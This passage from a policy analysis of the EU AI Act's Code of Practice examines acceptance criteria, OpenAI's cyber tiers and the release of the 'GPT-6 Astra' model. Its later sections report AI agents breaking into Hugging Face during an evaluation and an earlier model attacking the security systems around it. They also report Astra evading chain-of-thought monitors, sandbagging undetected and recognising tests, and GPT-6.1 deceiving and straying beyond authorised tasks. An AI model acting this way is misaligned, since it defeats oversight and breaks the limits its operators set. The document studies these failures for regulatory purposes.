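Simple addition seems better here because under-elicitation and later improvement are both reasons to expect a higher score, whereas random errors could push it either way. But a provider that preferred the square root could present it as standard statistics, and would only have to show that the choice was "appropriate".

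Measure 4.2 can still apply to the provider with the smaller margin, because it also covers cases where it is reasonably foreseeable that the risk will soon stop being acceptable. If the provider forecasts in its own Framework that its models will pass 50% within a few months, it has to prepare now. There is no similar provision for under-elicitation, but past results can help show whether an allowance is too small. If scores on a company's last three models each rose by about 8 points after release, an allowance of 4 points is difficult to defend.

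The provider sets both the margin and the point where the tier begins, so it can offset a generous margin by starting the tier higher. Moving the start from 50% to 55% has the same effect on the first decision as cutting the margin by 5 points.

### Holding a model back and adding safeguards

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. However, the first of the specific steps, to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, concerns only the model's availability on the market. There is no comparable step, such as an order to pause training, for a model that is still in training or that the company uses only internally.

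The evidence is also thinner during development. The provider must complete the full assessment before it puts a model on the market, but until then it can rely on lighter checks unless these suggest that it needs to look deeper. For loss of control in particular, a full assessment before release may come too late, because a model could in principle cause harm inside the company that built it.

Commitment 5 covers safeguards that make a model safer to use, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and giving access first to vetted users. They must be robust against people who try to defeat them. The provider must also test how well they work, and test them more thoroughly the more its decision depends on them.

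Commitment 6 covers security against theft and unauthorised access, and here the Code does set a minimum. Every provider must aim to protect its model at least against insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these external threats as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

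The drafters agreed on a common minimum for security but not for acceptable risk. An attacker's budget and skill are easier to describe than the amount of danger a society should tolerate. The AI Act's own cybersecurity requirement also gave the drafters more guidance on security.

### Is the test circular?

Under Measure 4.1, the provider must justify how its criteria ensure that systemic risks are acceptable. The glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that Signatories use to decide whether those risks are acceptable, but it does not define "acceptable". The test is therefore circular, because a risk is acceptable if it meets the provider's criteria, and the criteria are good enough if the risks that meet them are acceptable.

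The better reading is that "acceptable" has some meaning independent of the provider's criteria, although neither the Code nor the Act defines that meaning for these models. If "acceptable" meant whatever the provider's criteria made it mean, a company could treat a model's cyber risk as acceptable until the model can shut down a large country's power grid without human help, and that rule would pass automatically. The duty to justify the criteria would then have no effect, a result lawyers generally avoid when they interpret a text.

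But only part of the justification is circular. A provider also has to say how much harm could result from a model at a given tier with its safeguards in place. This is a factual claim that outsiders can check against tests, past incidents and the provider's own scenarios. In the power grid example, the company would also have had to write scenarios about attacks on hospitals and banks, and these would show serious harm far below its threshold.

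The provider must then judge whether that amount of harm is tolerable, and there is no outside standard for this judgment. The AI Office could reasonably reject the power grid rule as absurd. It would find it much harder to reject the criteria of a company that has excellent evidence but tolerates twice as much risk as a competitor. The company could reply that its figure is as acceptable as any other, and nothing in Measure 4.1 would prove it wrong.

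The acceptability test in Article 9 of the AI Act has the same weakness. But many of the high-risk systems it covers do familiar jobs, such as sorting applications, for which a tolerable error rate is easier to judge. A tolerable risk of an AI-assisted pandemic is harder to judge because there is much less to compare it with.

### What limits the provider's choice

The most important limit is that tiers and margins must both be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A cyber tier that a model could reach only after it had already enabled disasters would be useless for that purpose, so it would not meet the definition even if the provider sincerely believed it was appropriate.

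Gardhouse and colleagues are less optimistic. They write that providers select the measures they consider appropriate, so practice depends on the provider's own assessment, and that this flexibility invites divergent interpretations and complicates enforcement. The provider does decide first, but the glossary's definition does not refer to what the provider thinks, so the AI Office can apply the same definition and reach a different conclusion.

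Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework, and the glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers currently accept as best practice. If one company published a stricter cyber tier backed by better evidence, the AI Office could argue that competitors' Frameworks were no longer state of the art.

The competitors would probably answer that the state of the art concerns methods, and that tolerating less risk is not a method. The text mostly supports them, because the glossary describes best practice in terms of processes, measures and techniques. The word "governance" in the definition of the state of the art does leave some room for argument. These terms therefore put providers under more pressure to measure risk well than to accept less of it.

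The Code's recitals, the introductory statements that guide its interpretation, contain two further principles. Recital (g) recognises the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to ignore a serious danger. The recital applies this principle only to identifying risks, where providers should extrapolate from current trends in AI research and adoption. The AI Office could also use the principle to argue for a wider safety margin where evidence is poor, but the principle would not set a maximum level of risk.

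Recital (i) calls for purposive interpretation, which means reading each measure in light of its aim. This should help against tricks, such as defining a tier by a test that the company's models happen to be bad at. But the aim is "to assess and mitigate systemic risks", which is the language of Article 55. That article does not set an acceptable level of risk, so interpreting the Code by its purpose does not supply one.

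In the same recital, providers recognise that the chapter is to be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. The final Code drops the second draft's explicit commitment to follow guidance on the level of risk, but the AI Office could rely on recital (i) if it issued guidance on the meaning of "acceptable". A provider could challenge a numerical limit introduced this way by arguing that a recital helps to interpret duties and cannot create new ones. General guidance on what makes a justification convincing would be less open to that challenge.

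In their statement, the chairs urge the AI Office to provide continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology changes. The statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

Vague wording can also work against companies. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis of the second draft, argued that ambiguities in the text gave the AI Office substantial discretion over how to apply it. The same is true of the final version. A company can interpret "appropriate" in its own favour when it writes its criteria, but it cannot be sure that the AI Office will agree, and a cautious legal department may choose a stricter tier to avoid a dispute.

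### The shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models

Providers release many models that are no more dangerous than their earlier ones, such as smaller and cheaper versions, and Appendix 2 reduces the work for these. The provider compares the new model with a "safe reference model" separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for the reduced work on biological weapons but not on cyber offence.

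The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- Either it was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report on it.
- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models. For another company's model, the provider would need all the information necessary for a full assessment, including the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it works.
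- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm, and knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight tests, apart from negligible differences. The provider can disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, but it must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover missing information and measurement error.

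The provider of a qualifying model must still determine that the model's risks are acceptable, although it can reuse earlier work. It can avoid much of the outside scrutiny, including tests by independent evaluators and some reporting and publication duties. This is sensible if the model really is a weaker copy of one that experts have already examined.

Using a model as a reference is harder to defend if it dates from before July 2025, because the provider may never have run the Code's acceptance test on it. The "reasonable grounds" condition offers some protection, but it still treats such a model as safe unless there is reason to think otherwise. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market when the Code appeared. Their developers could in principle use all three as references, so the level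 of risk that companies were already taking in mid-2025 became a provisional safety standard.

This rule matters less in practice as models improve, because new frontier models will score well above anything from mid-2025, so their providers cannot use the comparison. It matters more for smaller models, which may match the 2025 frontier while many more people use them. Appendix 2 covers this wider use only through its general conditions, since wider use can create new scenarios or reasons for concern even when test scores stay the same.

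Small gains could also add up across models. If a provider ignores a one-point gain because it is minor, uses the new model as the reference for the next one, and does this ten times, the last model could score ten points higher than the first without outside evaluators having tested the increase. The better reading of Appendix 2 prevents this, because a reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped parts of it through the shortcut has not. The text does not state this directly, but the AI Office could easily clarify it.

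If a reference model later loses its status, for example, because an incident shows it was more dangerous than the provider thought, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market in the meantime, unless the provider concludes that its risks are no longer acceptable.

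## The criteria providers wrote for themselves, from August 2025

### Who signed

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as Signatories of the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. The Commission mentioned xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI announced that choice shortly before the duties began to apply, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

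TechInformed reported that Meta did not sign any part of the Code, having called it too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path". No Chinese company signed at the start, and none was on the list of signatories in September 2026, so developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have not promised to apply an acceptance test. Article 55 still binds Meta and these developers for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market.

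Probably far fewer than 21 companies need acceptance criteria. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signing the Safety and Security chapter is optional for a provider that has no model with systemic risk and does not intend to build one. The public list doesn't show which chapters each of the 21 companies signed.

A company can also write criteria without signing the Code. Meta, for example, has its own Frontier AI Framework, which OpenAI says influenced its choice of risks to track. The Code adds a duty to justify the criteria to the AI Office.

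### OpenAI's criteria for cyber offence

OpenAI published its criteria and then released a model that reached its highest cyber tier, so its case shows how a provider applies its written rules to such a model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on severe risks, last revised on 15 April 2025, three months before the final Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires, and also covers a Californian law on frontier AI. When OpenAI (2026) published the summary in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. The full Safety and Security Framework, which goes to the AI Office, may be more specific than the summary.

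METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the template mentioned earlier, is a useful comparison because it quantifies its cyber tier. METR does not prescribe these tiers and warns that the listed safeguards may not be sufficient.

| Cyber offence | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | METR: template, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
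| Highest tier | "Critical": the model, unaided, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal | Tier 3: almost the same wording | The model can carry out damaging attacks by itself, at no more than the cost of human experts |
| Tier below | "High": the model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations | Tier 2: similar, but described as a boost to small organisations | None |
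| Measurement | Automated tests, expert testing and an overall judgment | The same | Success at hacking tasks |
| Published figure | None | None | 50% success at tasks that take a median expert eight hours |
| Safety margin | Test results count as a minimum estimate of capability | The same, and OpenAI has treated a tier as reached when it could not rule this out | Depends on the uncertainty |
| Safeguards | High: security controls and protection against misuse and misalignment. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Matched to the model and its release, with no list for each tier | Strong security before development; identity checks, monitoring and filters before release |
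| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees risk for EU purposes | The company that adopts the template |

#### How OpenAI measures the tiers

OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the results with performance levels it has fixed in advance. A low score can rule out that a model has reached a tier. If the score is high, the company can gather more resource-intensive evidence, such as attacks by human experts or outside evaluations, because the score alone does not prove that the model has reached the tier. OpenAI then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

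This is a sensible way to use imperfect tests, but neither document gives the performance levels for cyber offence. An outsider can read what Tier 3 means but can't tell what score would make OpenAI investigate whether a model had reached it. By contrast, a competent evaluator could check whether a model had reached METR's tier by setting up suitable tasks and running the model on them.

A fixed number soon becomes outdated, however. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A company that had adopted METR's tier in 2025 would almost certainly have to treat a model like Astra as exceeding it. The company would then have to write a higher tier itself, because the template has only one cyber tier.

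#### The same tiers for much smaller harms

The Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower threshold. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to at least roughly $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

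The financial threshold is therefore more than a hundred times lower, but the top cyber tier hardly changed. A model could make a $2 billion attack much more likely without coming near Tier 3, for instance by helping criminals run many more familiar attacks. Tier 2 might cover such a model, depending on how much of the work the model automates. OpenAI does not explain in its summary why a tier designed for the larger harms also suits the smaller ones.

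#### The margin

OpenAI's clearest safety margin is that it may treat a model as having reached a tier if it cannot rule this out. It used this approach on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased.

Other Signatories have done something similar for biological weapons. METR notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all took a precautionary approach to whether Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, respectively, had reached the companies' equivalent biological tiers.

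This kind of margin has no size, so the arithmetic in the worked example above doesn't apply to it. It also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to rule out a tier. Two companies with the same test results and the same rule could disagree because one requires 95% confidence and the other 99%.

OpenAI also builds caution into its tests. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that Astra sometimes refused tasks during capability tests and that OpenAI counted these refusals as successes. This avoids mistaking a refusal for an inability. Martino Lena objects that the system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a model, presents this as a technical detail when it is a choice about which kind of error to prefer.

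#### Safeguards and decision-makers

Measure 1.1 calls for a description of the safeguards at each tier, but OpenAI's public summary contains only a general promise of mitigations suited to the model and its release. The April 2025 document was more specific about the High level, but for Critical it included only an instruction to halt development until the company had worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI therefore had a Critical tier for more than a year before it had published any safeguards for it.

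Under both documents, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations that the company's leaders can accept or reject. Outside experts may give their views, but neither document gives them a veto.

### Is there an accepted probability of harm?

OpenAI's published criteria do not specify an acceptable probability of harm. The Frontier Governance Framework states that the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but it refers to "acceptable levels" of risk without specifying them. The Preparedness Framework similarly requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

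*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the April 2025 version, pointed out early that the parts on safeguards generally don't give a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right, because a company can break a promise to stop 99% of dangerous requests, but it is hard to prove that a company has failed to minimise something sufficiently.

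The METR template has several figures, but none of them is an accepted probability of harm either. One of its safeguards for biological risk requires that thousands of hours of adversarial testing find no universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the model's protections across many requests. The standard is demanding and checkable, but it measures the strength of a safeguard. Someone would still have to estimate how often an attacker would succeed anyway and decide whether that rate was tolerable.

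Criteria in older industries often refer to outcomes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of a safety goal that no single failure shall cause loss of life. OpenAI's tiers, by contrast, describe what a model can do. The company decides how much danger to tolerate when it later judges whether a particular model's safeguards are good enough.

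### Harmful manipulation

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It planned to handle persuasion through bans on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of influence operations.

Three months later, the Code made harmful manipulation one of the four mandatory risks, so OpenAI had to bring it back. The Frontier Governance Framework has a heading for manipulation but sets no tiers under it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Manipulation is also missing from the list of risks for which the company currently estimates probability and severity.

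OpenAI's argument has some merit. An influence operation may consist of thousands of ordinary-looking messages, and a test of one conversation would miss what makes them dangerous. But Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks and makes no exception for those where research is new. OpenAI could still rely on monitoring if it set a tier, which could specify, for example, how persuasive a model has to be before the company monitors it more closely.

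Judging by the public summary, OpenAI does not meet the Code's requirement on manipulation. It would do so only if the full Framework contained tiers that the summary omits, which seems unlikely given how the summary describes the work.

METR's template has no tier for manipulation either, only a placeholder with a note that the developer should define one. Persuasion can be measured, though. Fortune (2025), reporting on OpenAI's decision to drop the category, mentioned research at Cornell University and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A similar experiment could support a tier based on how far a model shifts people's beliefs on average. Separating manipulation from good arguments would be hard, since talking someone out of a conspiracy theory is usually beneficial.

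### When a rival releases a comparable model

The Preparedness Framework contains a clause on "marginal risk". If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
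- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Fortune reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, but there is a reasonable case for it. If criminals can already use an equally capable, unprotected model, strict filters on OpenAI's model will do little to stop them while still hindering legitimate users, including security staff trying to find flaws before attackers do.

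The conditions are weaker than they look, because if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is "more protective". If every company promises only to be slightly more careful than the least careful one, that company effectively sets the level of protection for everyone.

#### Does the clause survive?

The Frontier Governance Framework does not contain the clause, but the April 2025 Preparedness Framework does, and OpenAI has not withdrawn it. When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating on 1 September 2026, it still linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to that version.

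A less noticeable passage in that version has a similar effect. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI applies the three conditions to lowering a requirement but not to this judgment, so it could take a rival's weak safeguards into account without saying so publicly.

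#### Does it fit Measure 4.2?

The test in Measure 4.2 is whether the risks from the provider's own model are acceptable. The marginal-risk clause is based on how much the model adds to existing danger, so the two can lead to different conclusions.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's unprotected model creates a 2% chance each year of a disastrous cyberattack. OpenAI's model would add 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards and 0.3 with weaker ones. Choosing the weaker safeguards would raise the total from 2.1% to 2.3%, which the company might not consider a meaningful increase. But if its acceptance criteria allow a model to add at most 0.2 points, the weaker safeguards fail regardless of what the rival did. If five companies each used the rival's risk to justify adding 0.3 points, they would add 1.5 points in total.

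OpenAI could try to make the clause compatible with the Code by writing it into its EU Framework as an acceptance criterion. It would then be hard to justify to the AI Office how a criterion that loosens whenever a competitor behaves badly "ensures" that risks are acceptable. The Code's rule on safe reference models also weighs against the clause, since that rule excludes models whose risks look unacceptable.

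Without such an amendment, the clause gives OpenAI no basis for relaxing safeguards in the EU. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause for Astra either, since it does not cite a rival's model in its explanation of the Critical rating or in the system card's safety overview.

### GPT-6 Astra: releasing a "Critical" model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks to tighten security. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the Critical level.

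In this situation, the April 2025 document requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

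OpenAI slowed its model development but did not halt it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reported that many Astra workloads were still paused. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, was also still paused. Work that met the new requirements continued, and OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

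Whether the partial pause complied with the rule depends on when the rule took effect. If it took effect when OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical, on 1 September, OpenAI never had to halt, because by then it also considered its safeguards sufficient. But OpenAI's precautionary approach treats a tier as reached when the company cannot rule it out, which would put the date at 7 August. In that case, OpenAI seems to have applied the rule only partially.

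OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August it said the Framework would "evolve". *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) both reported that a rewrite was under way. Astra came out on 3 September, two days after an announcement that still relied on the old version.

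#### Why OpenAI considered the risk low enough

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the reason in the words of the written criterion, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The company considered both the risk that a malicious person could use the model for an attack and the risk that the model could take harmful actions nobody had authorised.

OpenAI guarded against malicious users by training Astra to refuse harmful requests, adding filters, and initially limiting advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

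This is a big improvement, but 91.5% is hard to interpret without a target. If an attacker tried ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. The real chance could be much lower, since OpenAI has other safeguards besides refusals, or higher if attackers learn from their failures. So 91.5% is not obviously enough or too little, and to judge it, we would need OpenAI to say how much misuse it is prepared to accept.

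OpenAI's main safeguard against unauthorised actions was training the model to respect limits. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the simulations in which it was told to develop exploits, while Astra never did.

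As a rule of thumb, if a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. A 9 September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It also noted signs that the model can recognise when it is being tested.

#### The missing tier

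Astra's rating creates a problem that OpenAI doesn't discuss in its announcements, because the Code requires a tier that the model has not reached. The Critical threshold has almost the same wording as Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in the summary OpenAI published in May, so a model that reaches Critical has reached the top of the published scale.

To comply, OpenAI needed to add a fourth tier to its full Framework before it released Astra. Without one, the Framework has no threshold at which a still more capable model would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI had once planned to halt development at the "Critical" level, but a model at that level is now on general sale.

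#### Reduced monitorability

The release also presents a danger that does not fit neatly into the tiers. Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI monitors this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehavior. According to the system card, this monitoring became harder with Astra, which has more control over what it writes there than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information.

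When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. It stressed that most of these findings come from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

OpenAI released the model anyway. According to Martino Lena, the company treated the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

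OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two relevant rules, neither of which sets a threshold. If a model has High or Critical capabilities and can undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards must hold up despite this ability. OpenAI must also find a way around deliberate underperformance in tests or assume the worst plausible result.

OpenAI's argument satisfies the first rule only if its evidence of alignment is strong enough to compensate for weaker monitoring. But that evidence partly depends on monitoring. A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test, and reading its reasoning is one of the main ways to detect this.

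The rule on underperformance matters little for cyber offence, where Astra reached the top level anyway. It matters more for biology and AI research, where a model that deliberately underperformed could be placed in too low a tier. Astra has underperformed undetected when told to, so low scores from it are weaker evidence of low ability than low scores from an easily monitored model. There is no evidence that it has done this without being told to.

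The Frontier Governance Framework comes closest to a criterion for monitorability. In its tiers for loss of control, a Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection" across various evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought. Astra could evade some monitors some of the time, which might or might not count as reliable. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and the summary attaches no particular safeguards to them. The tiers therefore provide no visible basis for the decisive judgment that this loss of monitorability was tolerable but a further loss would not be.

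### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, weeks before its planned release (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

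Measure 4.2 is meant to produce this kind of outcome. But neither of OpenAI's frameworks sets a pass mark for honesty or for staying within authorised tasks. The cyber tiers describe capabilities, whereas the reported problem with GPT-6.1 was its behaviour. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before wider internal use, and it probably based its decision on a similar internal standard.

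OpenAI could write that standard into its EU Framework, since the Code allows tiers to take a model's tendencies into account. For now, outsiders know that GPT-6.1 failed, but without a published threshold they can't judge by how much. That makes it hard to say whether OpenAI would hold back a slightly better model, or the same model if competitors were further ahead.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, about seven weeks after the shelving. GPT-6.2 Astra also has a Critical cyber rating, so its release fell under the same written rule as Astra's, which required the safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The card assesses capabilities and safeguards separately, in line with the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI thus now manages a Critical rating from one release to the next, and whether a model comes out depends on the quality of its safeguards.

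### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This amounts to restricting a model's availability while adding safeguards, the first two steps in Measure 4.2 of the Code.

The stated condition for ending the pause concerns the filters, so a capability tier alone cannot explain the pause. Outsiders cannot check when Anthropic has met the condition "until the filters improve", because any improvement would satisfy it if read literally. A rule like the 95% requirement in the worked example would let them check.

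Anthropic also used considerable discretion in its earlier decisions that autumn. Martino Lena notes that the company did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and that a few days later it committed to having outside evaluators embedded in the company. She accepts that it could have made both decisions in good faith, but she objects that safety then depends on a company happening to have good motives. She considers this a poor substitute for a rule that the company would have to follow whatever its motives.

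## How the AI Office checks a provider's judgment, from August 2026

A Signatory decides for itself whether a model's risks are acceptable and does not need a licence from the AI Office to release it. It can put the model on sale the same day it sends the Office its reasons. The Office therefore usually checks the provider's judgment after release, starting from what the provider has written down.

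### What the AI Office sees

Signatories give the AI Office a Framework, which contains the acceptance criteria, and a Model Report, which applies them to a particular model. The Office receives both in full, except for any parts of the Model Report that national security law obliges the signatory to redact.

Measure 7.2 of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers the reasons for going ahead. The provider must include in its Model Report:

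- a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, with details of the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders had any input.

The conditions for failure are probably the most useful part for a regulator. The invented provider in the worked example above might write that its justification fails if its filters stop fewer than 95% of misuse attempts. If outside testers later got past the filters 10% of the time, the AI Office could hold the provider to its own statement without arguing about what "acceptable" means. A provider can weaken this check by listing only unlikely conditions, but the Office would see the list at release and could object then.

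The rest of the report contains the evidence, including test results, risk models, safeguards and any reports by external evaluators. For each relevant evaluation, the provider must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These samples let the Office's staff see, for example, whether a model failed at a task or refused it.

Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, a material change in the model's capabilities or use, and new test methods that cast doubt on the old results. A serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one also counts, so an accident at one company can oblige its competitors to re-examine their own models.

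If the provider changes a model deliberately, it must finish the update before it releases the change. In other cases it must do so within a "reasonable" time, which the Code does not define.

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but Measure 7.7 allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider immediately sends an interim report. The interim report contains the justification under Measure 7.2 and describes how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the detailed test evidence. For a model released on 3 September 2026, as GPT-6 Astra was, the full report could arrive as late as 24 September. Until then, the Office would know why the provider considered the model acceptable but might be unable to check whether the tests supported that judgment.

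### What the public sees

Measure 10.2 requires a provider to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The provider can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

A published summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The measure does not expressly require the provider to publish its margins, the test scores at which its tiers begin, or the conditions under which its justification would fail. An outsider needs these details to work out whether the provider followed its own criteria.

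There is good reason to keep some of them secret, because a precise account of how often a filter fails, and on what, would help attackers. The score at which a cyber tier begins is much less useful to an attacker, and publishing it would probably do a company no harm beyond embarrassment if it later changed it.

The AI Office cannot simply publish the rest, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to protect confidential information, including trade secrets. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) says that anyone who receives a provider's technical documentation has the same duty and must also secure it against theft. The public therefore mostly has to trust that the Office has read the documents and would act on a problem.

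### The Commission's powers

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the four main articles that the Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The conditions in the right-hand column follow the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
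| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For safeguards, when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
| 101 | Impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When a provider intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, gives misleading answers, refuses access or ignores a required measure |

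The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of €500 million is €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

A fine of that size might still be cheaper than delaying a successful model by several months. For the largest providers, the Commission's power to keep a model off the EU market is the more serious threat. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

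Before ordering anything under Article 93, the Commission will usually hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. As Cornelißen explains, the provider can offer commitments there, and the Commission can then make them binding. This could matter for delegated acceptance. If a provider offered to start its cyber tier at a lower score, the Commission could make that score binding on that provider without amending the Code or setting a level for anyone else.

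### Two ways to challenge a decision

The AI Office could argue that a provider broke its own acceptance criteria, or that the criteria were too lax to begin with.

In the worked example, the cyber tier began at a success rate of 50%, and the model scored 52% with the safety margin included. If the provider had released the model with only its ordinary safeguards, it would have broken its own rule, and the Office could prove this by comparing the Framework with the Model Report. If the provider had started the tier at 90%, the same release would have followed the rule, and the Office would instead have to show that 90% was too high.

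#### Breaking the criteria

Even for the simpler challenge, the Commission would have to show a breach of Article 55 as well as of the voluntary Code, because Article 101 provides for fines when a company breaches the Act. A provider that ignored its criteria could no longer point to the Code as proof that it had complied. It would need other proof, and would find it awkward to argue that it had adequately mitigated a risk that its own Framework classed as unacceptable.

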